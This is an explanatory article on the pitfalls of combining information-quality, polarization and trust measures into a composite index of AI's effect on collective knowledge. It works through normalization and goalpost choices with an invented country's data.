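# Pitfalls of composite indices for tracking AI's effect on collective knowledge

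## How a composite index is built

Collective knowledge is what the members and institutions of a society jointly know and can reliably find out. No single person holds much of it. A patient relies on a doctor, who relies on journals, which rely on reviewers. Voters depend on reporters and statistical offices for most of their beliefs about the economy. Philosophers call the study of this dependence social epistemology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* describes the field as the study of how people can best pursue the truth with the help of other people and institutions, or sometimes despite them.

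AI systems now answer many of the questions that people used to ask one another. Some researchers and public bodies want to track how this affects a society's shared knowledge. One way is to combine measures of information quality, political polarization and trust into a single score.

### Why governments and researchers want to know

AI could help or harm collective knowledge. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a Google paper, describes both possibilities for AI systems that gather, judge and produce knowledge on their own. Such systems could check facts at scale and transcribe oral traditions missing from archives. They could also steer most people towards the same sources, or create a false consensus by publishing what looks like several independent reports.

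The most worked-out case for concern is the mathematical model in Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026). It assumes that a good decision needs both general knowledge, which a community shares, and specific knowledge of one's own situation. People who make the effort to learn gain both, and a little of what they learn adds to the shared stock. The MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a plain-language summary of the model, gives the example of a software engineer who tracks down a rare bug and learns how to fix their own system. If the engineer also posts the solution on a public forum, mostly strangers benefit. An AI agent that fixes the bug directly removes the engineer's reason to learn, so the solution doesn't get posted. Each user gets a better answer today, but fewer people renew the shared stock.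 General knowledge also goes out of date, and people who have less of it gain less from studying their own case, so a stock that falls below a critical level can keep shrinking.

This collapse happens only if the AI is accurate enough and people cut their own effort sharply once it meets their immediate needs. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), a reply to the model, argues that summaries often overlook the condition about effort, and that collapse is unlikely where professional norms, curiosity or institutional duty keep people learning. Nobody can tell from the model alone which case a real country is in. Yet the MIT Stone Center uses it to recommend a temporary moratorium on agentic AI until public knowledge is back above the tipping point, followed by a permanent cap on the AI's accuracy. To follow this advice, a government would have to know the current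 level of public knowledge.

Some data on knowledge production exist, but they cover narrow areas. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tracks Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, from two years before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to three years after it. The researchers used an AI annotator to sort a sample of 54,600 questions by difficulty. Basic questions fell from an average of about 33.5 percent of the total before the release to about 6.7 percent at the end, while advanced questions rose from 15 to 53.8 percent.

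Whether that is a loss depends on the definition of collective knowledge. Han and colleagues define it as the shared body of knowledge that online communities produce together, so when people stop posting basic questions, the community produces less of it. Under the wider definition, which covers what a society can reliably find out, a programmer who gets the same answer from a chatbot has lost nothing, as long as the chatbot is right and people keep writing the material it learns from.

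Governments want to know how AI affects collective knowledge because they are already making rules about AI. In the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), the Secretary-General presented a panel of 40 experts whose job is to help close the "AI knowledge gap" and assess AI's effects on economies and societies. The same day, the United Nations (2026) described governments as making "consequential decisions about AI under great uncertainty". According to the Indian news site Onmanorama (2026), the panel found that AI makes persuasive content, including misleading content, easier to produce and target. The panel sees this as contributing to a gradual erosion of information integrity, which can weaken the "shared reality" that public trust, social cohesion and democratic deliberation need. Governments that read this finding could easily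 want one number that covers information quality, trust and cohesion.

### Indicators, indices and dashboards

An indicator is one measured quantity, such as the share of people who trust most news. A composite index is one score calculated from several indicators that have no common unit. It is also called a "composite indicator" (Saisana and Tarantola, 2002), the usual term in the technical literature. A familiar example is the Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme has published since 1990. By 2006, one review had found more than 160 composite indices. A dashboard shows a set of indicators side by side without combining them into one score. *20 lessons from 20 years* (Saisana, 2023) calls this a "scoreboard" and shows the European Union's Social Scoreboard, which had 14 headline indicators in 2016.

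The standard guide to building a composite index is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). The Commission's *Toolkit* page still lists it among the current guides.

The OECD notes that the public finds one score easier to interpret than many separate trends, and that it lets people compare countries and can show progress over time. Papadimitriou, Neves and Becker, who audit other people's indices at the JRC, add in *Behind the numbers* that an index can give a big-picture view and stimulate public debate. A newspaper can put "down four points since 2022" in a headline, which it could not do with eleven trends that point in different directions.

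The Handbook's worked example, the Technology Achievement Index, shows the drawback of this convenience. The United Nations built the index in 2001 from eight indicators. Finland scores 74 out of 100 and Japan scores 70, so the two countries look much alike. But Finland scores 19 on patents to Japan's 100, and 100 on university enrolment in science, mathematics and engineering to Japan's 36. A minister who saw only the totals would not know what to fix. A dashboard would show these gaps, but the minister would still have to decide whether the country was doing well overall.

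Practitioners disagree about whether to take the last step and combine the indicators into a single score. According to the OECD, supporters believe that a single score captures something real and attracts the attention of the media, and through them of policymakers. Sceptics would stop at the set of indicators because they regard the weights used to combine them as arbitrary. Saisana finds the supporters mostly among advocacy groups that build indices to advance a cause, and the sceptics among economists and official statisticians. The OECD declined to settle the dispute and recommends using an index to start a discussion. A score that a government used to decide on an AI moratorium would need much stronger justification than one used to start a discussion.

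### The steps and the formula

A builder gets from an idea to a published score in seven steps.

1. The framework defines the thing to be measured and divides it into parts.
2. Selection means picking indicators for each part that are relevant, sound and available for every country or year.
3. Normalization converts indicators in different units, such as percentages, degrees or dollars, to a common scale.
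4. Weighting fixes how much each indicator counts.
5. Aggregation combines the weighted indicators into one score.
6. Testing means recalculating the score under other defensible choices to see whether the result holds.
7. Presentation puts the score into a table or chart that its audience can read correctly.

The OECD divides the process into ten steps. It combines weighting and aggregation into one step and adds steps for filling gaps in the data, checking how the indicators move together, breaking the finished score down into its parts, and comparing it with other published measures. Developing the framework and selecting the indicators can take up to two thirds of the total time, according to the European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards*, a short later version of the same sequence.

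The framework is also the weakest part of an index of collective knowledge. Gross domestic product can be one number because economic theory supplies the weights, which are relative prices, and by 2008 statisticians had spent about fifty years refining the rules. Nobody has a comparable theory for combining trust in the news with the quality of what people read. Marchal and colleagues say that measuring collective epistemic health, roughly how well a society forms shared knowledge, is an open problem. They add that some harms, such as people losing skills they no longer practise, may take years to appear, and that AI changes so fast that any long study becomes outdated. In the Handbook, the OECD takes no position on particular frameworks and leaves a builder's peers to judge them. A builder can therefore follow every step correctly and still produce an index that measures something other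 than collective knowledge.

The arithmetic is simple. In its usual form, the score S is a weighted average of the normalized indicators:

S = w₁I₁ + w₂I₂ + … + wₙIₙ

A composite index can be calculated as a weighted sum, w₁I₁ + … + wₙIₙ, where I₁ is the normalized value of the first of n indicators and w₁ is its weight. Each weight lies between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. The OECD calls this by far the most widespread way of adding indicators up, though there are other ways of averaging.

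A common way to get the normalized values is the min-max method:

I = (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Here x is the raw value, and "lowest" and "highest" are the goalposts, the values that count as 0 and 1. When a higher raw value is worse, the builder subtracts the result from 1, so that a rise always means an improvement.

### An invented country

In this example, the statistical office of a fictional country wants to know how collective knowledge has changed since 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and chooses three indicators. The example uses invented data to keep the arithmetic simple.

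The first, Q, is information quality, the percentage of people's news and reference reading that goes to sources rated reliable. The second, P, is affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Pollsters measure it with a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own party 75 degrees and the other party 25 has a gap of 50. A larger gap is worse. The third, T, is the percentage of people who trust most news most of the time.

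One indicator for each part is few, since the European Commission recommends five to seven and accepts a minimum of three. But three numbers in total are enough to show how an index behaves, and with so few, mistakes are easy to find.

The office starts with the simplest options. It sets the goalposts at 0 and 100 for all three indicators, reverses P, and weights the indicators equally.

| Indicator | 2022 | 2026 | 2022, normalized | 2026, normalized |
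|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q: reading from reliable sources (%) | 70 | 58 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| P: gap in feeling between parties (degrees, higher is worse) | 50 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| T: people who trust most news (%) | 40 | 46 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Index | | | 0.533 | 0.547 |

The score is (0.70 + 0.50 + 0.40) / 3 = 0.533 for 2022 and (0.58 + 0.60 + 0.46) / 3 = 0.547 for 2026. Because it rose, the office's press officer can truthfully write that the country's index of collective knowledge improved.

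The index rose by 0.013 even though people moved 12 points of their reading away from reliable sources. That fall in Q took 0.040 off the score. But people felt less hostile to the other party, and the smaller gap between the parties added 0.033. More people also trusted the news, which added 0.020. Someone who saw the same three numbers separately on a dashboard might well call the change a decline.

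The office used ordinary methods to get this result. Percentages and thermometer gaps run from 0 to 100, most composite indices use equal weights, and most builders who combine indicators add them up. Another careful office could have chosen differently at each point, with equally good reasons. The finding of "improved" therefore depends partly on what happened in the country between 2022 and 2026, and partly on the choice of these three indicators, the 0–100 scales, the equal weights and the simple average. None of the three indicators measures AI, so even a solid improvement would leave open whether AI had anything to do with it.

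## Choosing measures of information quality, polarization and trust

The invented country's statistical office chose one indicator for each part of its framework. Other indicators exist for every part, and at least one of them would have turned the country's improvement into a decline.

### Information quality

Researchers mostly measure information quality in one of two ways. The cheaper way is to grade sources. Raters check whether an outlet corrects its errors, discloses its owners and separates news from opinion, and researchers then calculate the share of people's reading that goes to outlets with good grades. The office's indicator Q uses this method. One grade covers thousands of articles, so an office can afford to repeat the measurement every year. But the method counts a false story in a reputable newspaper as good reading and an accurate football report on a disreputable site as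 bad. It also misses reading that moves to a chatbot, unless someone decides how to grade an answer that mixes many outlets. And because Q is a share, it rises when people who used to read low-graded outlets stop reading anything.

The other way is to check the content that people see. For Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026), a group of fact-checking organisations and a Spanish university did this on six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. They collected about 3.3 million posts from October 2025 on the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. They then sampled 500 posts per platform in each country, with each post's chance of selection proportional to its views, and professional fact-checkers judged each one.

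| Platform | False or misleading (%) | Also counting abusive and borderline posts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 25 | 43 |
| Facebook | 15 | 34 |
| YouTube | 12 | 27 |
| X | 11 | 32 |
| Instagram | 8 | 16 |
| LinkedIn | 1 | 4 |

A borderline post supports a false story without stating anything false. Whether to count such posts is a matter of judgement, and the choice changes how the platforms rank. YouTube looks slightly worse than X when borderline posts are excluded and better when they are included.

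The table's 25 percent for TikTok is the share of false posts among widely seen posts on contested public questions, not among everything people watch there. The researchers searched for about 100 keywords per language. Half were neutral, such as "migrants", and half were words that often or mostly turn up in misleading posts, such as "climate scam". They then removed gossip, entertainment and sport. A different word list might give a different share. Science Feedback calculates the uncertainty from sampling and from disagreement among fact-checkers, but leaves the effect of the keywords to a separate study.

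Two measures from the same project can also show different trends, so an office's choice between them can determine whether it reports no change or a sharp deterioration. Between spring and October 2025, the share of false or misleading posts on X stayed broadly stable. Over the same months, habitual misinformers' engagement per post on X rose from about 4 times to about 10 times that of credible accounts with a similar following.

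The project is one of the few to measure AI's presence directly. AI had generated 24 percent of the false or misleading posts on TikTok and 19 percent of those on YouTube, though people might have made some of them without AI. The project covers only social media, so the figures leave out television, conversation and chatbots. They also depend on the platforms' cooperation. The researchers asked all six platforms for a random sample of posts, and only LinkedIn sent one.

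Some researchers prefer not to judge content. A paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, proposes sixteen groups of baseline measures that governments could collect for decades, such as device ownership, advertising spending and internet outages. Most of these measures leave out the substance of what people publish, because judging it can introduce bias and is easy to politicize. A government could therefore collect all sixteen groups and still not know how much of what its citizens read is true. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet found measures of information comparable to temperature or water levels in climate science.

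### Polarization

The feeling thermometer, the source of the office's indicator P, measures hostility between political camps. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro compared twelve countries over four decades and found that the gap between people's ratings of their own party and of other parties rose most in the United States, from 27.4 degrees in 1978 to 56.3 in 2020. The gap shrank in six of the other countries.

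The gap does not show which feeling changed. In the example, P fell from 50 to 40 degrees because people warmed to the other party, say from 25 to 35. It would have fallen just as far if they had cooled towards their own party from 75 to 65 and felt the same about the other one. In a country with six parties, the pollster also has to decide which of them count as "the other side".

Issue distance measures disagreement. Pollsters ask people to place themselves on a scale, for instance from 1 (the government should provide far fewer services) to 7 (far more), and subtract the average of one party's supporters from the average of the other's. The result may not match how the two camps feel about each other, since camps only one point apart on every issue may still detest each other.

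Hostility seems more harmful to collective knowledge than disagreement, since it leads people to dismiss evidence because of who offers it. Disagreement can help, because opponents have a motive to look for mistakes in each other's arguments. A fall in issue distance might mean that people in a country have resolved a question through debate, or that they have stopped debating it.

Low hostility is ambiguous too, because people may get along or may have lost interest in politics. In a country that jails opposition leaders, opposition supporters may not tell a pollster how warmly they feel towards anyone, which would make the measured gap small. The office's formula counts every fall in P as an improvement, so suppressing the opposition could raise the country's score for collective knowledge. An office that uses P should at least publish next to it how many people feel free to say what they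 think about politics.

### Trust

The best-known trust series tracks the share of people who say they trust most news most of the time. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026* (2026), which surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, found that trust in news was at its lowest since the series began in 2015. The University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low* reports that the share was 37 percent and that it fell in 29 markets.

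Other surveys ask about trust in scientists, courts, governments or statistical offices. Cologna and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 72,000 people in 68 countries and found an average trust in scientists of 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. People in a country can trust its scientists and distrust its newspapers, so an index builder needs to specify whom a trust indicator covers. Even a question about trust in news is vague, because someone who used to read a national paper and now follows a commentator on video may give the same answer as before but mean something different by "news". Researchers who run surveys online also have to screen out answers written by AI.

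Trust helps people know things only if those they trust deserve it. A patient who believes a quack may be worse off than one who believes nobody. In the example, the rise in trust offset half of what the index lost when people moved their reading away from reliable sources. But people may have come to believe the worse sources they were now reading, in which case the rise should have lowered the index. Likewise, the real fall to 37 percent could be damage, or it could be readers noticing that some news deserves less trust than they used to give it.

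One repair is to measure trust discernment, which means how much more people trust reliable sources than unreliable ones. Suppose the office asks about a list of named outlets, half of them reliable and half not, and gets these results:

| Average share of people who trust | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| reliable outlets (%) | 55 | 56 |
| unreliable outlets (%) | 25 | 36 |
| all outlets on the list (%) | 40 | 46 |
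| Discernment (reliable minus unreliable, in points) | 30 | 20 |

Overall trust rises from 40 to 46, as before, but nearly all of the increase is in trust in unreliable outlets. If the office replaces T with discernment and keeps the 0–100 scale, the index now falls from (0.70 + 0.50 + 0.30) / 3 = 0.500 to (0.58 + 0.60 + 0.20) / 3 = 0.460.

Discernment is a better measure of what the office cares about, but it is harder to measure well. It requires a list of which outlets are reliable. The office already uses such a list for Q, so an error in the list, or a political fight over it, would now affect two of the three indicators. The choice of outlets also matters. People tend to distrust names they have never heard of, so if the unreliable outlets on the list are obscure, the public will look more discerning than it is.

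Subtraction also discards the level of trust. Someone who trusts every outlet and someone who trusts none both score zero. A public that gives reliable outlets 90 percent and unreliable ones 60 gets the same 30 points as a public that gives them 40 and 10, although far fewer people in the second public would believe an accurate warning about an epidemic. Finally, some people tend to trust everything. Subtracting one answer from the other removes this general tendency but keeps the random error in both, so the office needs a larger survey to detect a change. Publishing the two trust figures separately would avoid some of these problems but add one more indicator.

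### Borrowing a published index

Instead of collecting its own data, the office could use an existing index. Working with colleagues for the International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body in Zurich, Esser, Solis and Chan (2026) compared ten such indices in *Resilience and vulnerability to misinformation and disinformation in political information environments*. Scholars, think tanks, advocacy groups and technology companies had built the indices to show which countries are most at risk from false political information.

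The ten indexes differ in their theoretical assumptions, their methods and the aspects of a country's information environment they emphasize, so a country's rank depends partly on which index is used. Esser and colleagues warn against overinterpreting rankings and advise comparing several complementary measures.

They also say that the scores are not estimates of how much disinformation there is. Most of the indexes use proxies, which may be structural (such as the legal protection of journalists), perceptual (such as how much false news people think they see) or behavioural. Similarly, a fire-risk score based on the number of wooden houses and the distance to the nearest fire station can help decide where to build a station, but it does not measure how many houses burned down last year.

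Open Society Institute – Sofia's *The Media Literacy Index 2026* (2026) has this design. It ranks 41 European countries by their potential to withstand disinformation, from Denmark, Finland, Ireland and the Netherlands with 71 points each to Kosovo with 16. The institute describes its ingredients as predictors of media literacy, if not media literacy itself:

| Ingredient | Weight (%) |
|---|---|
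| Press freedom score from Freedom House | 20 |
| Press freedom index from Reporters Without Borders | 20 |
| Reading score in PISA, the OECD's tests of 15-year-olds | 30 |
| PISA science score | 5 |
| PISA mathematics score | 5 |
| Enrolment in higher education | 5 |
| Trust in other people | 10 |
| Use of digital tools for political participation | 5 |

None of the index's eight indicators counts false posts, so Slovakia's score of 47 against Spain's 57 does not show that Slovaks see more disinformation than Spaniards. The index is also poorly suited to tracking AI's effects. Freedom House last published its press freedom score in 2017, and the PISA results come from tests taken in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Three fifths of the 2026 index's weight therefore rests on data that AI chatbots cannot have influenced.

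The index includes trust, and more trust always raises a country's score. Trust contributes 9.5 of Denmark's 71 points and 2.3 of Cyprus's 33. Open Society Institute – Sofia justifies including it by citing people's distrust of institutions, the mainstream media, politicians and experts. But the index measures trust in other people in general, which the institute calls a related indicator.

An office that included the Media Literacy Index in its own index could count some things twice. Suppose it combines four equally weighted indicators: the Media Literacy Index, the press freedom index from Reporters Without Borders, polarization, and trust in other people. Press freedom has a nominal weight of 25 percent, but it also makes up 40 percent of the Media Literacy Index, so its real weight is 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.35. Trust in other people gets 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.275. A reader who sees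 only the four names and the equal weights can't tell. The office can fix this with a simple but tedious step, which is to list the components of every index it borrows and remove duplicates before combining them.

### One quantity or several parts

Whether double counting is a problem depends on how the indicators relate to the concept being measured. In reflective measurement, one hidden quantity causes all the indicators, so they are interchangeable and overlap between them is harmless. A vocabulary test, for example, deliberately asks fifty questions about the same thing, and the tester can drop one and still measure vocabulary. In formative measurement, the indicators make up the concept, as rent, food and transport make up a household's total spending. Leaving out rent gives a different quantity, and counting it twice inflates the total.

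For indices of wellbeing, the distinction is set out in equations by da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing*. In the reflective model, each indicator depends on the hidden quantity η:

xᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ

Here λᵢ says how strongly indicator i responds to η, and εᵢ is error. In the formative model, η depends on the indicators:

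η = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + … + γₙxₙ + ζ

The γs say how much each indicator contributes, and ζ stands for whatever the indicators miss.

Data on how the three measures move together could rule out the reflective model. If the errors are unrelated, the covariance of any two indicators is λⱼλₖVar(η), where Var(η) is the variance of the hidden quantity. With P reversed so that higher is better, every λ should be positive, and so should every covariance. A country where collective knowledge improved should tend to see better reading, less hostility and more trust. If many countries showed the example's pattern of falling quality and rising trust year after year, the three measures could not be signs of one thing.

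A positive correlation would settle much less, because a shared cause can produce one. Rich democracies tend to have good schools, free newspapers and trusting citizens, so almost any two measures of these things will correlate across countries. Even so, the correlation is loose. In the Media Literacy Index, Portugal and Serbia both score 34 for trust in other people, but Portugal scores 66 and 69 on the two press freedom measures, while Serbia scores 26 and 23. It would be more useful to follow the same countries over many years and see whether the measures rise and fall together.

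The formative model, which does not require the indicators to correlate, fits better here because trust in the news and the reliability of what people read are not interchangeable. The fit is imperfect, though, because hostility and trust are, strictly speaking, conditions that help or hinder collective knowledge rather than parts of it.

It is also unclear whether polarization causes disinformation or results from it. Humprecht, Esser and Van Aelst's *Resilience to Online Disinformation* groups 18 Western democracies by how well they can withstand false information, and finds low resilience in the United States and the polarized countries of Southern Europe. Open Society Institute – Sofia calls polarization both a cause and a result of disinformation. If it is partly a result, an index that adds polarization (P) to information quality (Q) counts some of the same damage twice.

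A builder who chooses the formative model has to show that the list of indicators is complete, because leaving one out changes the concept, whereas under the reflective model it only loses some precision.

### The stock and diversity of knowledge

The office's list is not complete, because none of its three indicators measures how much the society knows. That is the quantity at the centre of the knowledge-collapse model of Acemoglu and colleagues, in which people who get good answers from AI stop making the effort that renews the shared stock. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, reduce the core of it to one line:

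next year's stock = (1 − δ) × this year's stock + λ × average effort

Here δ is the share of general knowledge that goes out of date each year, and λ (different from the λᵢ above) is how much a unit of people's effort adds to the shared stock.

An example with invented numbers shows how slowly this could work. Suppose the stock starts at 100, 5 percent of it goes out of date each year, and people's contributions add 5, so it stays at 100. If AI halves the contributions to 2.5, the stock falls to 97.5 after one year and about 80 after ten, and eventually settles at 50. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, the outcome is worse because contributions keep falling as the stock shrinks.

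People may get better advice throughout this decline than they did before it. If the AI's answers were accurate and people trusted them, an index of reading quality, polarization and trust could rise every year until the collapse. An index builder who takes the model seriously would want at least one indicator of what people add to the shared stock of knowledge. A second could measure how well a community pools what its members learn, since better pooling always raises welfare in the model.

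Those indicators are hard to find, and the best evidence concerns single websites. A study cited by Kallel and El Louadi found that questions on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable platforms, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research finding that people read and write less on Wikipedia about subjects that ChatGPT covers well. But Kallel and El Louadi object that programmers may be doing the same reasoning in private chats and company wikis. The knowledge would then still exist, but strangers could no longer find it, which is a loss if collective knowledge is defined to include what people can find out.

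They also suggest that people may spend the time they save on harder problems and share what they learn. Han and colleagues found a growing share of advanced questions on Stack Overflow, which would fit this. But that share can grow while the number of advanced questions falls, if the number of basic questions falls faster.

Tests of what adults can do would come closer to measuring the stock of knowledge. The OECD has tested adults' literacy, numeracy and problem-solving, but the Carnegie Endowment paper notes that the tests are sporadic and that few countries have taken part more than twice. An office that wanted an annual figure would have to pay for its own tests.

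The diversity of knowledge is missing too. A society in which everyone has learned the same five solutions to a problem knows less than one in which different groups know fifty between them. AI may be reducing this variety. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, cite a comparison of 27 language models whose answers contained a significantly narrower set of claims than basic web searches. They took eight families of open models and compared each model trained only to predict text with the version its developer had trained further to follow instructions. They gave the models 64 differently worded requests for a way to deal with climate change, 50 times each, and sorted the solutions into 48 topics to see which became more or less common after the further training. In their tests, a model specialised in climate questions helped to preserve a broader range of ideas.

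In a related theoretical result, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues show in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* that replacing several specialised local AI systems with one global system worsens learning on at least one subject.

A rise in diversity can also be good or bad, depending on the question. Peter and colleagues point out that further training should make models more accurate and less toxic, which by itself leaves fewer possible answers. One answer is better than six on whether vaccines cause autism, but six are probably better than one on how to cut emissions from cement. An office that added a diversity indicator would first have to sort questions into settled and open ones, and people would fight over that list as they do over lists of reliable outlets. It would also need to know how much of people's information comes from chatbots, because a narrow set of answers does little harm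 in a country where few people use them.

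## Putting the indicators on one scale

The statistical office set its goalposts at 0 and 100 for all three indicators. This treats a point on each as equally important, so the choice is less neutral than it looks, and other goalposts turn the country's improvement into a decline. The OECD notes that builders can sometimes skip normalization when the indicators already share a standard, as in an e-business index whose indicators were all percentages of companies. The office's indicators don't share one, since Q and T are percentages of different things and P is in degrees.

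### Four common methods

Suppose that trust in the news is 20, 30, 40, 50 and 70 percent in five countries. A year later, it has fallen from 70 to 60 percent in one country and stayed the same in the other four. The table shows how four methods score the country where trust stayed at 40 percent.

| Method | Formula | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | position, counted from the lowest | 3 | 3 |
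| z-score | (x − mean) / standard deviation | −0.12 | 0.00 |
| Min-max, using each year's lowest and highest values | (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest) | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Distance to a fixed reference (here 70, the best value in year 1) | x / reference | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Ranking keeps the order of the countries but discards the distances between them. In the OECD's data on average years of schooling in 23 countries, Israel (9.6 years) is five places above Ireland (9.4), while Sweden (11.4) is only one place above Australia (10.9). The advantage of ranks is that one extreme value can't distort them.

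A z-score gives a country's distance from the average in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the countries are spread. It keeps the relative distances between countries and gives every indicator the same spread, so no indicator dominates merely because countries differ more on it. But it discards the indicator's absolute level, so an average country scores zero however bad the average is.

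Min-max scaling also keeps the relative distances and puts every indicator between 0 and 1, but it does not give them equal spreads. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) point out in *Ratings and rankings* that no linear rescaling can equalize both ranges and spreads, so a builder has to accept unequal ranges or unequal spreads.

Distance to a reference keeps proportions, so a country at 35 percent scores half as much as one at 70. This works only if the scale has a true zero. In an OECD example, an index of temperature and humidity divides each country's value by the leading country's. One country's score rises very slightly between two years if the temperatures are in Celsius and falls if they are in Fahrenheit. Survey scales have the same problem. If average trust in scientists rises from 3.0 to 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, the increase is 20 percent, but it would be 30 percent if the pollster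 numbered the same answers from 0 to 4.

If trust fell by 10 points in all five countries, the ranks, z-scores and yearly min-max scores would not change, because these methods only compare countries with each other. That is a serious fault in an index meant to track AI, since the same few chatbots reach most countries at about the same time. Of the four methods in the table, only the fixed reference would show this shared loss.

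### How narrower goalposts reverse the result

The office avoided this fault by using min-max scaling with fixed goalposts, but it still had to decide where to put them. On most such indicators, no country has ever come close to 0 or 100, so a careful office could well choose a range that countries have occupied. Suppose that in comparable countries Q has stayed between 50 and 80, the gap between the parties between 20 and 70 degrees, and T between 20 and 70. The office uses these values as its goalposts and keeps the same data and equal weights.

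| Indicator | Goalposts (worst to best) | 2022, normalized | 2026, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q (70, then 58) | 50 to 80 | 0.667 | 0.267 |
| P (50, then 40) | 70 to 20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| T (40, then 46) | 20 to 70 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Index | | 0.489 | 0.462 |

The index now falls by 0.027, and the press officer has to report that collective knowledge declined.

The reason is that a narrower range magnifies changes. When an indicator changes by Δx, its normalized value changes by Δx divided by the distance between the goalposts. On the 0–100 scale, the 12-point fall in Q lowered its normalized value by 12/100 = 0.12. On a 30-point scale, the same fall lowers it by 12/30 = 0.40, more than three times as much. The office also narrowed the ranges for P and T, but only to 50 points, so their gains only doubled. The goalposts therefore affect how much each indicator counts, even though the formula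 still weights them equally.

Only the width of each range affects whether the index rises or falls. With P and T on 50-point ranges, their combined gain is 10/50 + 6/50 = 0.32, and Q's 12-point fall outweighs it if Q's range is narrower than 12/0.32 = 37.5 points. If the office had left P and T on the 0–100 scale, any range for Q narrower than 75 points, such as one with goalposts of 20 and 90, would have turned the improvement into a decline.

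This can happen only because the indicators moved in opposite directions. If all three had improved, the index would have risen under any goalposts. Normalization often matters less than it does here. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) ranks 135 countries by how well they govern AI and tests the ranking under seven normalization methods. Switching between these methods changed the ranks less than switching to equal weights or to a geometric average did. One likely reason is that the 17 policy indicators behind 60 percent of the score already share a scale of 0 to 22 points. Indicators of information quality, polarization and trust have no common scale.

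### Why yearly rescaling spoils a trend

Many builders set the goalposts at the lowest and highest values observed that year. Adeleke and colleagues do this for the indicators they take from other organisations. This works for ranking countries in one year but not for tracking a trend. In the table of four methods, the country with 40 percent trust went from (40 − 20) / (70 − 20) = 0.40 to (40 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.50. Its people trusted the news as much as before, but its score rose because people in another country had lost trust.

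The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) had a similar problem when it sorted countries into four equal groups by their Human Development Index (HDI). The boundaries moved every year, so governments could not clearly see their progress, and a country could move up a group only if another moved down (UNDP, 2015). UNDP went back to fixed boundaries in 2014.

One of the two usual remedies is to fix the goalposts in advance. *Human Development Report 1994* did this for the HDI, setting the range for life expectancy, for example, at 25 to 85 years (UNDP 1994, technical notes). *Indicatori comuni del PNRR e framework SDGs* (2023), an Italian proposal for an index linked to the European Union's recovery plans, mentions the practical advantage that nobody has to normalize the data again each year.

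The other remedy is to take the lowest and highest values across all countries and years. This makes scores from different years comparable, but each new year of data can bring a new extreme. The OECD warns that the builder must then recalculate all the earlier scores.

Fixed goalposts also change eventually. UNDP now starts the range for life expectancy at 20 years instead of 25. For a country with a life expectancy of 60, that change alone raises the normalized value from 0.583 to 0.615. UNDP (2014) announced fixed maximums for the HDI and hoped to keep them for at least five years. It also warned readers not to compare scores across editions of its report, because the agencies that supply the data keep revising them. For comparisons over time, it published a separate table of trends calculated from consistent data. An office that tracks AI would need a similar table.

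### When AI pushes an indicator past the goalposts

The HDI shows how quickly values can exceed a fixed range. UNDP's *Human Development Index and its components* (2025) lists a life expectancy of 85.5 years in Hong Kong, against a maximum of 85, and an income per person of $166,812 in Liechtenstein, against a maximum of $75,000. Australian children can expect 20.7 years of schooling, against a maximum of 18. UNDP treats such values as equal to the maximum. For income, it does this deliberately so that additional income above the maximum does not raise a country's score.

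In an index of collective knowledge, an indicator is more likely to fall below its lower goalpost. Suppose that by 2030 people in the invented country get so many answers from unreliable chatbots that Q falls to 44, below its lower goalpost of 50, while P and T stay at their 2026 values. The office has three options, and each has a drawback.

The office can set Q's normalized value to 0, which gives an index of 0.373. If Q then falls to 30, the index stays at 0.373, so it stops responding just when the damage is greatest. Or the office can let the normalized value go negative, to −0.20, which gives an index of 0.307. This index still follows the decline, but 0 no longer means the worst case, and a geometric mean can't handle negative numbers.

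The third option is to widen the goalposts, say to 20 and 80, and recalculate the index for every year. This seems the most thorough solution, but it changes the results for past years. Q's range is now 60 points, above the threshold of 37.5, so the index rises from 0.544 in 2022 to 0.584 in 2026. The decline that the office reported in 2026 turns back into an improvement because of what happened in 2030. An office that changes its goalposts should publish the old and new series together, so that readers can see which changes come from the data.

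### Outliers and skewed data

An extreme value causes trouble even when it falls inside the range. Suppose an indicator counts AI-made false posts per thousand, and six countries have 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 100. With min-max scaling over the observed range, the country with 6 gets (6 − 2) / 98 = 0.04 before the office reverses the scale. The first five countries therefore all score between 0 and 0.04, and the indicator does little more than separate the sixth from the rest. Z-scores don't solve this. Paruolo and colleagues expect them to work poorly when the data are very skewed, with most values close together and a few far out on one side.

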